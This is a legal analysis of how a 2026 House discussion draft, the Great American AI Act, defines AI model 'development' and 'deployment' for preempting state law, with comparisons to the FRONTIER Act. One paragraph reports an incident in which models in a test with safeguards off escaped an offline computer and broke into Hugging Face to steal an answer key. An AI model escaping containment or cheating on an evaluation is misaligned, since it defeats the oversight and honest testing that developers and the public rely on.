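# How a Federal AI Statute Can Define What Developers Do Before Releasing a Model: Training Objectives, Weight Changes and Safety Thresholds

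## What the definition says and the terms needed to read it

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (GAAIA) is a discussion draft of a bill for the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026. Section 121 would bar states for three years from regulating the "development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate what happens once a model is in other people's hands. How much power the states would lose depends heavily on what "development" means. The meaning comes from one sentence, section 121(e)(3), which breaks down as follows:

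1. Development means "the acts performed or directed by a developer" with respect to an AI model. A company that orders a contractor to do the work has directed an act, so handing the work to someone else does not take it outside the definition.
2. The acts must come "prior to its deployment". In section 121, to deploy a model is to make it available for use, copying or combination with other software.
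3. The word "including" then introduces three kinds of act. One is determining training or fine-tuning objectives, that is, deciding what the training process should make the model better at.
4. Another is training, fine-tuning or "otherwise substantially modifying the weights or other parameters" of a model.
5. The last is evaluating a model and deciding whether it satisfies "applicable safety or capability thresholds for deployment". Here the drafters repeat the words "prior to deployment", although the opening words already put that limit on every act in the sentence.

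The definition just above this one defines a "developer" as a person or entity that both sets the objectives and performs or directs the training, fine-tuning or substantial modification before deployment. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the new, fine-tuned model. Neither section 121 nor the draft's general list of definitions defines training, fine-tuning, objectives or thresholds, so readers have to rely on what those terms mean in engineering practice.

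### How developers make and release a model

GenLaw's *Glossary*, a reference on machine learning and law, describes a model as a mathematical tool that takes an input and produces an output, and gives a very small example. The tool takes today's temperature and reports whether it is above or below average for a given place. Call the temperature *x* and the average *w*:

*f*(*x*; *w*) = "above" if *x* > *w*, and "below" otherwise.

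The number *w* is a parameter, or weight. Computing *w* from ten years of local readings is called training the model, and the readings are the training data. Recomputing *w* for another town changes the model's behavior without changing the formula.

Section 101(4) of GAAIA follows the same scheme. It defines an AI model as the set of parameter values or weights that define a function from input data to output predictions, where a machine learning process has calculated those values from training data. The set contains one value in the temperature tool and billions in a large language model, which takes text as input and predicts the next fragment of text.

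To make such a model, the developer first gathers text, code and images, removes duplicates and junk, and decides what else to leave out. When training begins, the weights are random numbers and the output is noise. The training software feeds in a passage, measures the error between the model's prediction of the next fragment and the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The training objective at this stage is to reduce that error. GAAIA reserves the term "frontier model" for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, but the development definition has no such minimum.

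A model that has been through only this process continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data, toward a narrower aim. The developer may train the model on sample conversations that people wrote, or have it produce many answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. In the second method, the objective is a reward score instead of prediction error, and whoever designs the score strongly influences how the finished model behaves.

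Evaluation means testing the model. Staff and outside testers measure how well it writes software, whether it gives useful help to someone building a weapon, and how easily a user can persuade it to ignore its restrictions. The developer compares the results with levels it set in advance and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Testing does not change the weights, but after a bad result developers often fine-tune the model further and then test it again.

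Employees may use the model internally, to write code or run experiments, before any customer does. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the safety frameworks that section 111 of GAAIA requires of large developers must cover both internal and external deployment decisions. A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. In both cases, developers usually continue fine-tuning after release and put out updated versions, sometimes under the same product name, so "prior to its deployment" sets a single cutoff in work that continues after it.

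### A model and a system built on it

A chatbot is an AI system, and the model is one component of it. Suppose a large laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it. A small software firm uses that access to build a customer-service chatbot for shops. The firm writes standing instructions that tell the model to discuss only orders and returns, connects the chatbot to a shop's order records, adds a filter that catches abusive messages, and designs the chat window. Shops then put the chatbot on their websites. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry's trade association, describes the same arrangement, in which one company develops the model, another integrates it into an application, and another uses the application in its business.

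The software firm can make many changes without altering the model's weights. It can edit the instructions to get shorter answers. If customers start to mention self-harm, it can add a filter that recognizes such messages and displays a helpline number. None of this is development under section 121, because the model has already been deployed and the firm did not train it. But if the firm obtains the weights and fine-tunes them on a shop's old customer conversations, it becomes the developer of the fine-tuned model.

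Commentators disagree about how much a company can fix without changing the model itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), argues that all core safety work happens at the development stage, and that deployers cannot make the changes meaningful compliance requires because they have no access to training data or weights. That is fairly accurate for a firm that rents access through an API, but a firm that downloads published weights can retrain them. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay defending the draft's approach to state law, points to disclosures, account settings, output filters, parental controls and human review, all of which chatbot operators can use without changing the model. Both are right about some harms. A filter can block a forbidden topic, but it is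 a poor remedy for a model that has learned to rank job applicants unfairly.

The same essay warns that state AI laws often use "developer" for anyone who builds an AI product and "deployer" for whoever puts it to use. The software firm in the example would be a developer in that sense, but its work counts as deployment under GAAIA.

### What the definition does inside section 121

A statutory definition takes effect only through the clauses that use the defined term, so no company can violate section 121(e)(3) and no agency enforces it. The clause that matters here is subsection (b), under which no state, city or county may establish, continue in effect or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The words "continue in effect" mean that the ban would cover existing laws as well as future ones.

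To read subsection (b), one substitutes the definition for the word it defines. For example, a state law might order AI developers to withhold any model that scores above a set level on a test of weapons knowledge. The definition expressly includes deciding whether a model meets a capability threshold for deployment, and the state law dictates the outcome of that decision, so subsection (b) would very probably block it. If Congress struck the words about thresholds, whether subsection (b) blocked the law would depend only on the definition's general opening words, and the state would have a stronger case.

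The definitions in subsection (e) apply only to "this section" of the draft. In GAAIA's whistleblower rules and the duties of its federal AI center, "development" keeps its ordinary, looser meaning. Section 123, which sets up a program for documenting models, defines "artificial intelligence model" differently for its own purposes, as a software component that produces outputs from a defined set of inputs.

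Subsection (b) is a preemption clause. Under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress may also specify which state laws it means to displace, which is called express preemption. Unless federal law preempts them, states may regulate AI companies under their ordinary powers, as several already do. Courts must decide how far an express preemption clause extends, and commentators already disagree over what "specifically regulating" would cover.

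The remaining subsections narrow the bar or limit how long it lasts. Subsection (c) preserves state laws of general applicability, such as a consumer-fraud statute that applies to every business, and remedies under the common law, the judge-made rules that let an injured person sue for negligence. It also preserves state laws on activities that occur upon or after a model's deployment, including the offering and use of systems, products and services that incorporate a model. A last exception preserves powers that GAAIA gives the states. For example, state attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports on large developers and could sue over violations of the audit rules.

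Subsection (d) ends the arrangement three years after enactment unless Congress renews it. The transparency rules in section 111 and the audits by licensed outside organizations in section 112, which are the main federal duties GAAIA offers in exchange, expire on the same schedule. But section 121 has no delayed starting date, so it would override state laws on the day of enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to retain an auditor.

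### From the 2025 moratorium to December 2026

Section 121 is narrower than earlier federal proposals. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget reconciliation bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, that version would have stopped states and municipalities from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI, broadly defined. Its backers renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws, but it was still removed from the bill. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

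Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. GAAIA's section 111 borrows heavily from California's law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with the three state laws, lists a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" and a different penalty structure among the changes.

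GAAIA ran to 269 pages and included titles on workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as rules for frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the preemption plan. The release came days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Four other members, two from each party, joined in releasing the text. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said the bill would set a national standard for how companies develop AI models while letting states continue to protect children. Her statement appeared in the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), which also invited comments before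 any formal introduction.

On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the episode showed how badly the government needed a statute written for the purpose. He called GAAIA's federal rules the best yet proposed but judged the draft net-negative because of how much state law he thought section 121 would displace.

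In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concentrates on frontier models and deals with state law in a separate section. It keeps GAAIA's basic system of published safety frameworks and licensed outside assessors but changes who must comply. GAAIA defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act defines it as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The licensed assessments apply to a smaller class of developers with at least $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. The bill's general list of 22 definitions does not include "development".

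Neither text was law in early December 2026. Congress could still enact preemption through another bill, and the annual defense authorization is an obvious candidate because Congress regularly attaches unrelated measures to it. The House print of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, has nine divisions, including a water-projects act, a forestry act and one headed "Other Matters". None is devoted to AI, but section 121 is less than three printed pages long, and a provision of that length would fit in any of them.

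## Whose acts count, on which models, and whether the list is complete

Most of the definition's reach comes from its general opening words. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes only those words and describes development as "broadly defined". Informed readers disagree about the definition's breadth partly because they focus on different parts of it. Bullock, who calls the definition "quite broad", is thinking mainly of the range of acts it covers. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls the preemption extremely narrow because the acts must concern a model and not a finished product.

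### Who is a developer

GAAIA's definition of development depends on the word "developer," but it is not circular. The draft's two conditions for being a developer are setting the objectives and performing or directing the training, and a court can check both without knowing what "development" means.

The two definitions overlap, since both mention objectives and training. Once a company meets the definition of developer, everything it does or orders "with respect to" its model before deployment can count as development. That includes evaluation, even though evaluating a model does not make anyone a developer. For example, if a university group gets early access to a model and tests it for racial bias on its own initiative, the tests are not development, because the group trains nothing and nobody ordered the tests. The same tests would be development if the model's developer hired the group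 to run them.

The draft leaves "directed" to its ordinary meaning. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company "operates" a subsidiary's polluting factory only if it manages, directs or conducts operations specifically related to pollution; ordinary oversight of the subsidiary is not enough. By analogy, an investor who approves a laboratory's budget probably does not direct its training runs, but a manager who decides what the runs are for does.

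A data-labeling contractor shows people pairs of chatbot answers and records which they prefer. It sets no objective and trains nothing, so it is not a developer. But if a laboratory writes the labeling instructions and rejects batches that depart from them, it is directing the work, and the labeling is part of the laboratory's development. When a vendor assembles a dataset on speculation and sells it to any buyer, that work is not part of a laboratory's development, because no developer directed it. The distinction matters because subsection (b) bars laws that regulate development, whoever those laws address, so a state could not avoid the bar just by aiming its training rules at the contractor.

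A cloud host rents out chips, and the customer's software determines what they compute. The host is not a developer, and its decisions about land, power and cooling are not acts on a model, so this definition does not protect it from a state rule on water use. A state rule ordering hosts to shut down any customer's training run above a certain size is a harder case, because it applies to the host but stops training, which the customer performs.

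The definition may leave a custom model with no developer. Suppose a hospital chain pays an AI firm to fine-tune a model that summarizes discharge notes, and specifies that the summaries must never omit a medication. The hospital has set the objective in the everyday sense. The firm turns that aim into a reward score, which is the objective in the engineering sense, and runs the training. On a generous reading, both are developers, since the hospital sets the aim and directs the work by contract, while the firm chooses the score and performs the training. On a strict reading, neither may be. If "directing" requires control over how the work is done, the hospital only ordered a result, and if the "objective" is the hospital's aim, the firm only carried it out. Without a developer there is no development, so state law would apply in full. A court would probably avoid that result by holding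 that choosing the reward score is enough to make the firm a developer, but the text does not require it to.

### When software does the work

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do much of the work of building models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human research.

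An AI agent cannot be a developer under GAAIA, which limits that status to a person or entity. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for federal statutes, defines "person" to include companies and associations but not software. So an agent's work counts only if the developer either performed it, using the agent as a tool, or directed it.

This is easy to satisfy for the work behind OpenAI's figure, because people still assign that work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on bounded pieces of it. OpenAI defines a research intern, the stage it said it reached in September, as a system that completes well-defined tasks "under human direction". An employee who tells an agent to run twelve fine-tuning experiments overnight has directed twelve acts of development, even if nobody reads the results until morning.

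The text is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own experiments. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose such a system notices that a model is weak at chemistry, decides to train for it, and picks the reward score. A developer must be a person or entity that determined the objective, and no employee did. A company would hardly want to conclude that there was no developer, because it would then lose its protection from state law by automating the decision. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal law on electronic contracts, lets software form a binding contract so long as its action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A court could similarly attribute the choice of objective to the company that built the system, gave it computing time and kept the resulting weights. Section 121 of GAAIA contains no such attribution rule, and adding a sentence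 to supply one would remove the doubt.

Agents also do things nobody asked for. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section review of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong, recounts an incident that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026. During a capabilities test with safeguards turned off, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a computer that had no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to steal the answer key. OpenAI directed the test but did not, in any ordinary sense, direct the break-in. However the break-in is classified, a state law requiring laboratories to isolate unreleased models during testing would regulate how developers evaluate them, which is part of development.

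### A model made only of weights

GAAIA defines an AI model as a set of weights, so the instructions and tools around a chatbot's model are part of the system, not the model. A search tool, for example, is ordinary code that runs when the model's output calls for a search. But teaching the model when to call the tool usually takes fine-tuning, which is development.

Some filters are AI models and others are ordinary software. A list of banned phrases is ordinary software, but many filters are classifiers, which are small models trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. A company that trains its own self-harm classifier is therefore the developer of that model. A state could still require chatbots to have a self-harm filter, since the rule would govern how companies offer a product. A state rule on which examples must be used to train the filter would be much more exposed to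 preemption.

The opening words bring back some uncertainty, because an act need only be "with respect to" a model. A laboratory may write a chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions) months before release and test the unreleased model with it. The testing is evaluation, which counts as development. Writing the prompt could count too if "with respect to" means only "connected with", but the better reading is that it does not count. GAAIA separately preserves state laws on offering systems that incorporate a model, and *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* points out that the draft defines "artificial intelligence" as a system and "artificial intelligence model" as something else. The broader reading would erase much of that distinction.

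California's frontier law, SB 53, defines the same term more broadly. An "artificial intelligence model" is an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the text published by the legal site Counsel Stack. A prompt and a filter fit within that definition far more easily than within GAAIA's. A state rule about "models" may therefore partly concern things that are not models under GAAIA, and courts could not assume that the word means the same thing in both laws.

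The federal definition is narrow about which components count as a model but sets no minimum size. A bank that fits a credit-scoring formula with twelve coefficients to its past loans has trained an AI model, provided the fitting counts as machine learning. The essay estimates that companies release dozens of significant frontier models a year, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions of AI systems, and treats model development as the business of a few firms. Section 121 covers every model, so the number of frontier models is a poor guide to its reach. The essay also says that most companies building AI systems do not train their own models. This is probably true of chatbots but less certain for credit scoring, fraud detection and hospital risk scores, where firms often fit models to their own records.

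### What "including" does to the list

Development "means" the acts a developer performs or directs on a model before deployment, so no other acts qualify. The definition "includes" three kinds of act, but courts usually take "including" to introduce examples, so an unlisted act can still be development if it fits that description.

The leading case is *Federal Land Bank of St. Paul v. Bismarck Lumber Co.* (1941). Congress had exempted federal land banks from state taxation, "including" their capital, reserves and income. A land bank bought lumber in North Dakota and refused to pay sales tax on it. The tax's defenders argued that the exemption covered only the items Congress had mentioned. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the word "including" "connotes simply an illustrative application of the general principle".

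Examples still influence how courts read the general words around them. This canon is called *noscitur a sociis*, roughly "a word is known by its companions". The related canon *ejusdem generis* usually applies to catch-all words at the end of a list. *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) is the most useful precedent here because, like GAAIA's definition, the statute followed a general term with examples. Somali plaintiffs had sued a former government official over torture, and he claimed the immunity that federal law gives a "foreign state". The statute said that this term includes political subdivisions, agencies and instrumentalities. The Supreme Court accepted that the list might be only illustrative, but everything on it was an entity, and the Court took that as evidence that the term did not cover an individual official.

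The two cases are compatible because *Bismarck Lumber* leaves the list open to unlisted acts and *Samantar* limits which ones qualify. The acts listed in GAAIA either shape the weights or determine whether the finished model is fit for release. An unlisted act that does either should qualify, but whether any other act does is open to argument.

Choosing training data clearly qualifies. It may already be part of "training", and if it is not, it determines what the weights will contain as surely as the choice of objective does. Opponents and sponsors agree on this. ARI lists control of training data among the things that make a company a developer. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan name California's training-data law among those the draft would preempt.

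Securing the weights is the closest case. Encrypting a file of weights and limiting which employees can copy it are plainly acts with respect to a model, so the general words cover them if read alone. But these measures neither shape nor test the model, and a developer needs them as much after release as before. Section 111 of GAAIA makes large developers address the cybersecurity of their weights, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable safety incident. A company could argue that Congress regulated weight security itself and meant to displace state rules on it. A state could answer that the drafters mentioned weight security in section 111 but left it out of section 121. On the text alone, the state has the slightly better argument, because *Samantar* gives a court a reason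 to limit the general words to acts that resemble the examples.

Documenting how a model was trained does not change the model, so a court that insisted on resemblance to the listed acts might exclude documentation. But a state law that requires the record may still regulate development, because the record is about training and the developer has to keep it while training. The sponsors evidently see it that way, since the California law they expect to preempt requires developers to publish summaries. This reading has a considerable drawback. ARI argues that after an AI system harms someone, the training and development record is often the only evidence of what went wrong. Section 123 of GAAIA itself provides for a pilot program to create a documentation template.

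### Any model, but few developers with duties

Section 121 blocks state laws on the development of "any" AI model, but the federal duties in sections 111 and 112 apply only to "frontier developers". A frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

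| Who trains the model | Duties under sections 111 and 112 | State development laws blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, revenue over $500 million | Published risk framework, audits every six months, transparency reports, incident reports | Yes |
| Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, revenue over $50 million and up to $500 million | Transparency reports, incident reports | Yes |
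| Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, revenue of $50 million or less | None | Yes |
| No model over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, any revenue | None | Yes |

Descriptions of the draft often overlook the word "any" and refer only to frontier models. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the federal lane is, generally speaking, "frontier model development". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise says that the draft preempts state laws on developing frontier models.

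At least part of the mismatch is deliberate. Trahan said in the same interview that the sponsors chose to keep mid-size firms, open-weight developers and researchers out of the federal regime, so that the burden of compliance falls where the risk is. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gives the same reason for displacing California's training-data law, which binds both startups and frontier laboratories. The policy is coherent, because a small developer would escape differing state training rules while states could still act against harm that its model causes in use. Critics answer that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", a test that *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* attributes to Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI.

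The policy is harder to defend for a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The same review gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which has more than $3 billion in funding. It could train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without having to report to the government. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California, New York and Illinois laws apply a revenue test only to *large* frontier developers, so a laboratory with no revenue can still have basic duties in those states. GAAIA would remove those duties without replacing them.

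The computing threshold also leaves a gap, even for companies with large revenues. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, but it needs a transparency report only when it releases a new *frontier* model. It can release a model below the threshold without a report, however capable that model is, and states could not fill the gap with rules on how the company trained the model.

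GAAIA provides for revising its numbers. Starting by January 1, 2028, the director of the federal AI center would recommend each year whether to update key definitions, and the Secretary of Commerce could make rules. Trahan expected the preemption to expire in December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026, so the first recommendation could arrive more than a year into a three-year ban on state laws. Changing "any artificial intelligence model" to "any frontier model" would bring section 121 into line with Trahan's description of it. But if the threshold stayed at 10<sup>26</sup>, that change would leave a capable model trained with less computing outside both the federal reporting duty and the ban, and every state could regulate how its developer trained it.

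## When the period before deployment begins and ends

The definition covers a model of any size, but only until the model is deployed. The post-deployment clause, section 121(c)(2), then preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model". "Upon" includes the release itself, so a state could regulate the warnings that a developer publishes on launch day. Because the bar on state law lasts until deployment, a narrower definition of "deploy" leaves states less to regulate.

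GAAIA specifies when the period ends but not when it begins. The draft defines a model as consisting of weights, so strictly speaking no model exists yet when a laboratory chooses a training objective. But that choice is the first act listed in the definition, so the period must start before the model exists, and no later than when the laboratory sets objectives for a particular training run. A state permit that a laboratory needed before starting the run would fall inside the period, while hiring researchers would fall outside it because hiring is not an act on any particular model.

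Bullock calls the post-deployment clause "somewhat opaque", while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* says it clearly means that state laws on AI systems generally survive. The clause is clear enough for a law that deals only with products on the market, but less clear for one that covers activities both before and after deployment. Suppose a single state statute requires developers to keep records of their training runs and requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine. That statute is "applicable to" activities after deployment, so on a literal reading the clause would save all of it, including the record-keeping duty. A court would almost certainly save only the operators' duty, but the draft lacks the usual wording for that result, *to the extent that*.

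The timing that matters is that of the regulated activity, whenever the state goes to court. The essay points out that Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, bars the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system "that has not been deployed", and concludes that Texas cannot enforce the law against model development. But according to Bullock, TRAIGA prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes. A company could do everything the law forbids before release and pay the penalty afterwards. Waiting until release to sue does not turn training into a post-deployment activity. (The essay's distinction between systems and models is a better argument for TRAIGA's survival.)

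### Two meanings of "deploy"

GAAIA defines "deploy" twice. The definition in section 121 covers making any AI model "available for use". The general definition in section 101(8), which governs the transparency rules, is narrower. It covers only frontier models that the developer makes available "to a third party", and it excludes access given for "the development or assessment of such model". The FRONTIER Act follows section 101(8) closely, but it excludes access only where developing or evaluating the model is the "primary purpose".

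Suppose a bank tries an unreleased model on real loan files for a month and sends the laboratory its complaints. The bank is partly assessing the model and partly doing its own business. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would ask which purpose was the main one. Under section 101(8), it is unclear whether some assessment is enough. Section 121 has no exclusion for testing, so the trial is deployment whatever its purpose.

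Section 121's definition controls preemption because it is more specific and the general definition applies only to frontier models. Courts also usually presume that Congress intends different meanings when it uses different words in two sections of one statute. A state would argue that the drafters required a third party and excluded testing in section 101, and would have done so again in section 121 if they had intended the same limits there.

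The definition of "deploy" matters much less in the FRONTIER Act. It determines when a developer must provide a transparency report, but the bill limits state power mainly according to the subject of each state law.

### A release in six steps

Suppose GAAIA is in force and a laboratory brings a new chatbot model to market in 2027. The last column applies the FRONTIER Act's definition to the same events.

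| Date | Step | Under section 121 | Deployed under the FRONTIER Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Training ends | Development | No |
| March 1 to May 2 | Staff use the model internally | Disputed | No |
| May 3 | Outside evaluators begin testing | Disputed, probably development | No |
| May 24 | Twenty selected customers get access | Deployment | Yes, unless the access is mainly for evaluation |
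| June 14 | The public gets access | Deployment | Yes |
| July 26 | New weights replace the old ones | Retraining: disputed. Release: deployment | Yes, on release |

Read literally, section 121 means the laboratory deploys the model on May 3, because the evaluators can use it, but that reading is hard to accept. The definition of development includes evaluating a model "prior to deployment", and GAAIA requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risk. If giving testers access counted as deployment, a laboratory would lose its protection from state law by having its model tested properly. Bullock describes a recent executive order that called for a voluntary program, headed by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before deployment. Under the literal reading, a laboratory that sent a model to that program would have deployed it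 to the government. A court could avoid this result by reading "use" to mean use for the recipient's own purposes. An exclusion like the FRONTIER Act's would make this explicit.

The May 24 release almost certainly counts as deployment, because Section 121 sets no minimum number of users and the selected customers want the model for their own work. The FRONTIER Act also treats such a limited release as deployment. If security requires confidentiality, the developer may send its transparency report to the Commerce Department and wait to publish it until it deploys the model without those restrictions.

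The public launch on June 14 therefore changes nothing under section 121, and neither would publishing the weights later, because the laboratory has already deployed the model. GAAIA's preemption section does not distinguish between ways of releasing a model, whereas a draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball lists separate "distribution modes", including open weights, hosted access through an API or user interface, and on-device distribution. If the laboratory published the weights in December, a state could regulate that step as an activity after deployment. For transparency purposes, however, releasing the weights can count as a substantial modification that requires a new report.

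Staging can also decide whether a state law applies. Suppose a state requires fifteen days of child-safety testing before a chatbot opens to the public. The laboratory in the table could do that testing between May 24 and June 14, after deployment, and the state would have a good case for applying its law under the post-deployment clause. A competitor that went straight from its own tests to a public launch would have to do the testing before deployment and could argue that the law regulates development, so the law might bind only the more cautious company.

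### Internal use

The state can argue that internal use is deployment because employees who write code with a model are using it, the laboratory made it available to them, and section 121 does not require a third party. GAAIA's rule on catastrophic-risk reports refers to "internally deployed models," and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also refers to internal deployment. On this reading, the laboratory deployed its model on March 1, and the states could regulate what it did with the model from then on.

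That result is the argument's main weakness. The outside testing in May and the decision to release would both come after deployment, leaving little for the definition's words about deciding whether a model meets thresholds "for deployment" to cover. Other provisions also distinguish deployment from internal use. Section 111 lists the decision whether to "deploy" a model separately from the decision whether to "internally utilize" it, and the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders repeatedly lists "development, deployment, or internal use" as separate activities. In ordinary speech, too, a company makes a product available to other people. Internal use is better read as coming before deployment.

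Internal use does not have to count as development, although supporters of preemption would say it must, since the developer is doing something with a model before deploying it. If *Samantar* limits the definition's general words to acts like the listed examples, the definition covers only acts that shape a model or test its fitness for release. An engineer who has the model repair a billing program does neither. A state could therefore require human approval before an unreleased model changes a company's financial records. The post-deployment clause would not protect that rule, but it would not have to, because the rule does not regulate development.

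Some state rules on internal use are more vulnerable to preemption. A state that required testing before staff could use a model would be regulating the model's evaluation. Staff who use a model to grade practice answers for its successor are developing the successor. The dispute would arise as soon as GAAIA took effect, since California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. It matters most for a model that a laboratory never releases. If all internal use were development, that model would stay in its pre-deployment period indefinitely, and states could not specifically regulate its use. GAAIA's own duty to manage internal risks would bind only large frontier developers.

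Adding *including to the developer's own personnel* after "available" would let states regulate internal use, but it would also let them regulate most safety testing. Adding *internal use* to the list of acts that count as development would preempt state regulation of internal use. Borrowing the FRONTIER Act's third-party requirement would establish only that internal use is not deployment, and courts would still have to decide whether it is development. A better amendment would leave "deploy" unchanged and state in subsection (c) that states may regulate a developer's internal use of a model, except its use in training or evaluating models. That would also match the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's description of section 121, which says without any time limit that the section does not preempt laws "regulating AI use or deployment".

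### Updated weights

The American Action Forum finds it hard to tell where development ends because developers keep fine-tuning models after release. In the timeline, the laboratory spends the six weeks after the public launch fine-tuning the model and replaces the weights on July 26. Whether those six weeks count as development depends on whether the July model is a new one.

The text gives supporters of preemption a strong argument that an updated model is a new model. Under section 101(4) the weights are the model, so changing them creates a different model, with its own deployment on July 26 and its own period before that. Section 121(e)(2) supports this reading, because it makes whoever fine-tunes an existing model the developer of "that fine-tuned artificial intelligence model". On this reading, a laboratory that was always preparing an update would always be developing a model.

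A state would answer that the six weeks of work also came after the deployment of "an" AI model, the one customers had been using since May. The post-deployment clause begins "Nothing in this section preempts", so it prevails over subsection (b) wherever both apply. But if "an" is taken literally, then once any company had deployed any model, every later training run in the country would come after the deployment of an AI model, and section 121 would preempt nothing. The clause has to mean the deployment of the model that the activity concerns, so the answer still depends on whether the July model is the same model as the May one.

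States can find better support elsewhere in GAAIA. Section 111 requires a transparency report for a frontier model that "is new or includes a substantial modification", which implies that a model can change substantially without becoming new. The definition of a frontier model adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run, as if both belonged to one model. The FRONTIER Act addresses modified models directly. It lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a dangerous model. Unless they provide otherwise, the orders also apply to any model made by modifying the original's weights, such as by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. Without that rule, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and argue that the order did not cover the result.

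For section 121, the argument for a new pre-deployment period is still the stronger one, because that section contains the sentence about fine-tuned models, while the evidence for continuity comes from other provisions. A new period would have a limited effect, because the old version remains subject to state law while people use it, and the new one becomes subject to state law on release. A state could order a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm within thirty days, but it could not prescribe the retraining. The company would choose between a filter, retraining and withdrawal. The difficult orders are those that a company can realistically obey only by retraining, which Bullock expects courts to treat as regulating development.

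Giving each set of weights its own pre-deployment period would also weaken the states' position on internal use. Laboratories often fine-tune a model again between the first staff trials and the public launch. Even if giving staff one version in March counted as deployment, the version released to customers in May would be a different model with its own pre-deployment period.

Congress could settle the matter in the states' favor by providing that *a model remains deployed when its developer modifies its weights*, or in favor of preemption by providing that *each modified set of weights is a separate model*. It could also provide that only a substantial modification starts a new pre-deployment period. That would keep small corrections under state law, but the statute would need a workable test of what makes a change substantial.

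### Models that learn while in use

The weights of most chatbots stay fixed between updates. A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences usually stores them as text and adds that text to later conversations, which changes the system but not the model. Some models adjust their weights while in use. A phone keyboard may adapt its predictions to its owner's typing, and a video site's recommendation model may learn continuously from what people watch. These models have almost no interval between training and use.

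If a model keeps learning after release, supporters of preemption could argue that every adjustment is training and that each new set of weights exists, at least briefly, before anyone uses it. A state would reply that the company has long since deployed the model and that learning is now part of how the product works. The state has the better argument about the adjustments, because a definition that includes "evaluating and deciding" whether a model is ready assumes a stage at which the developer can still hold it back, and a continuously learning model has no such stage after release. Choosing the objective and what the model will learn from is still development if the company does it before the first deployment.

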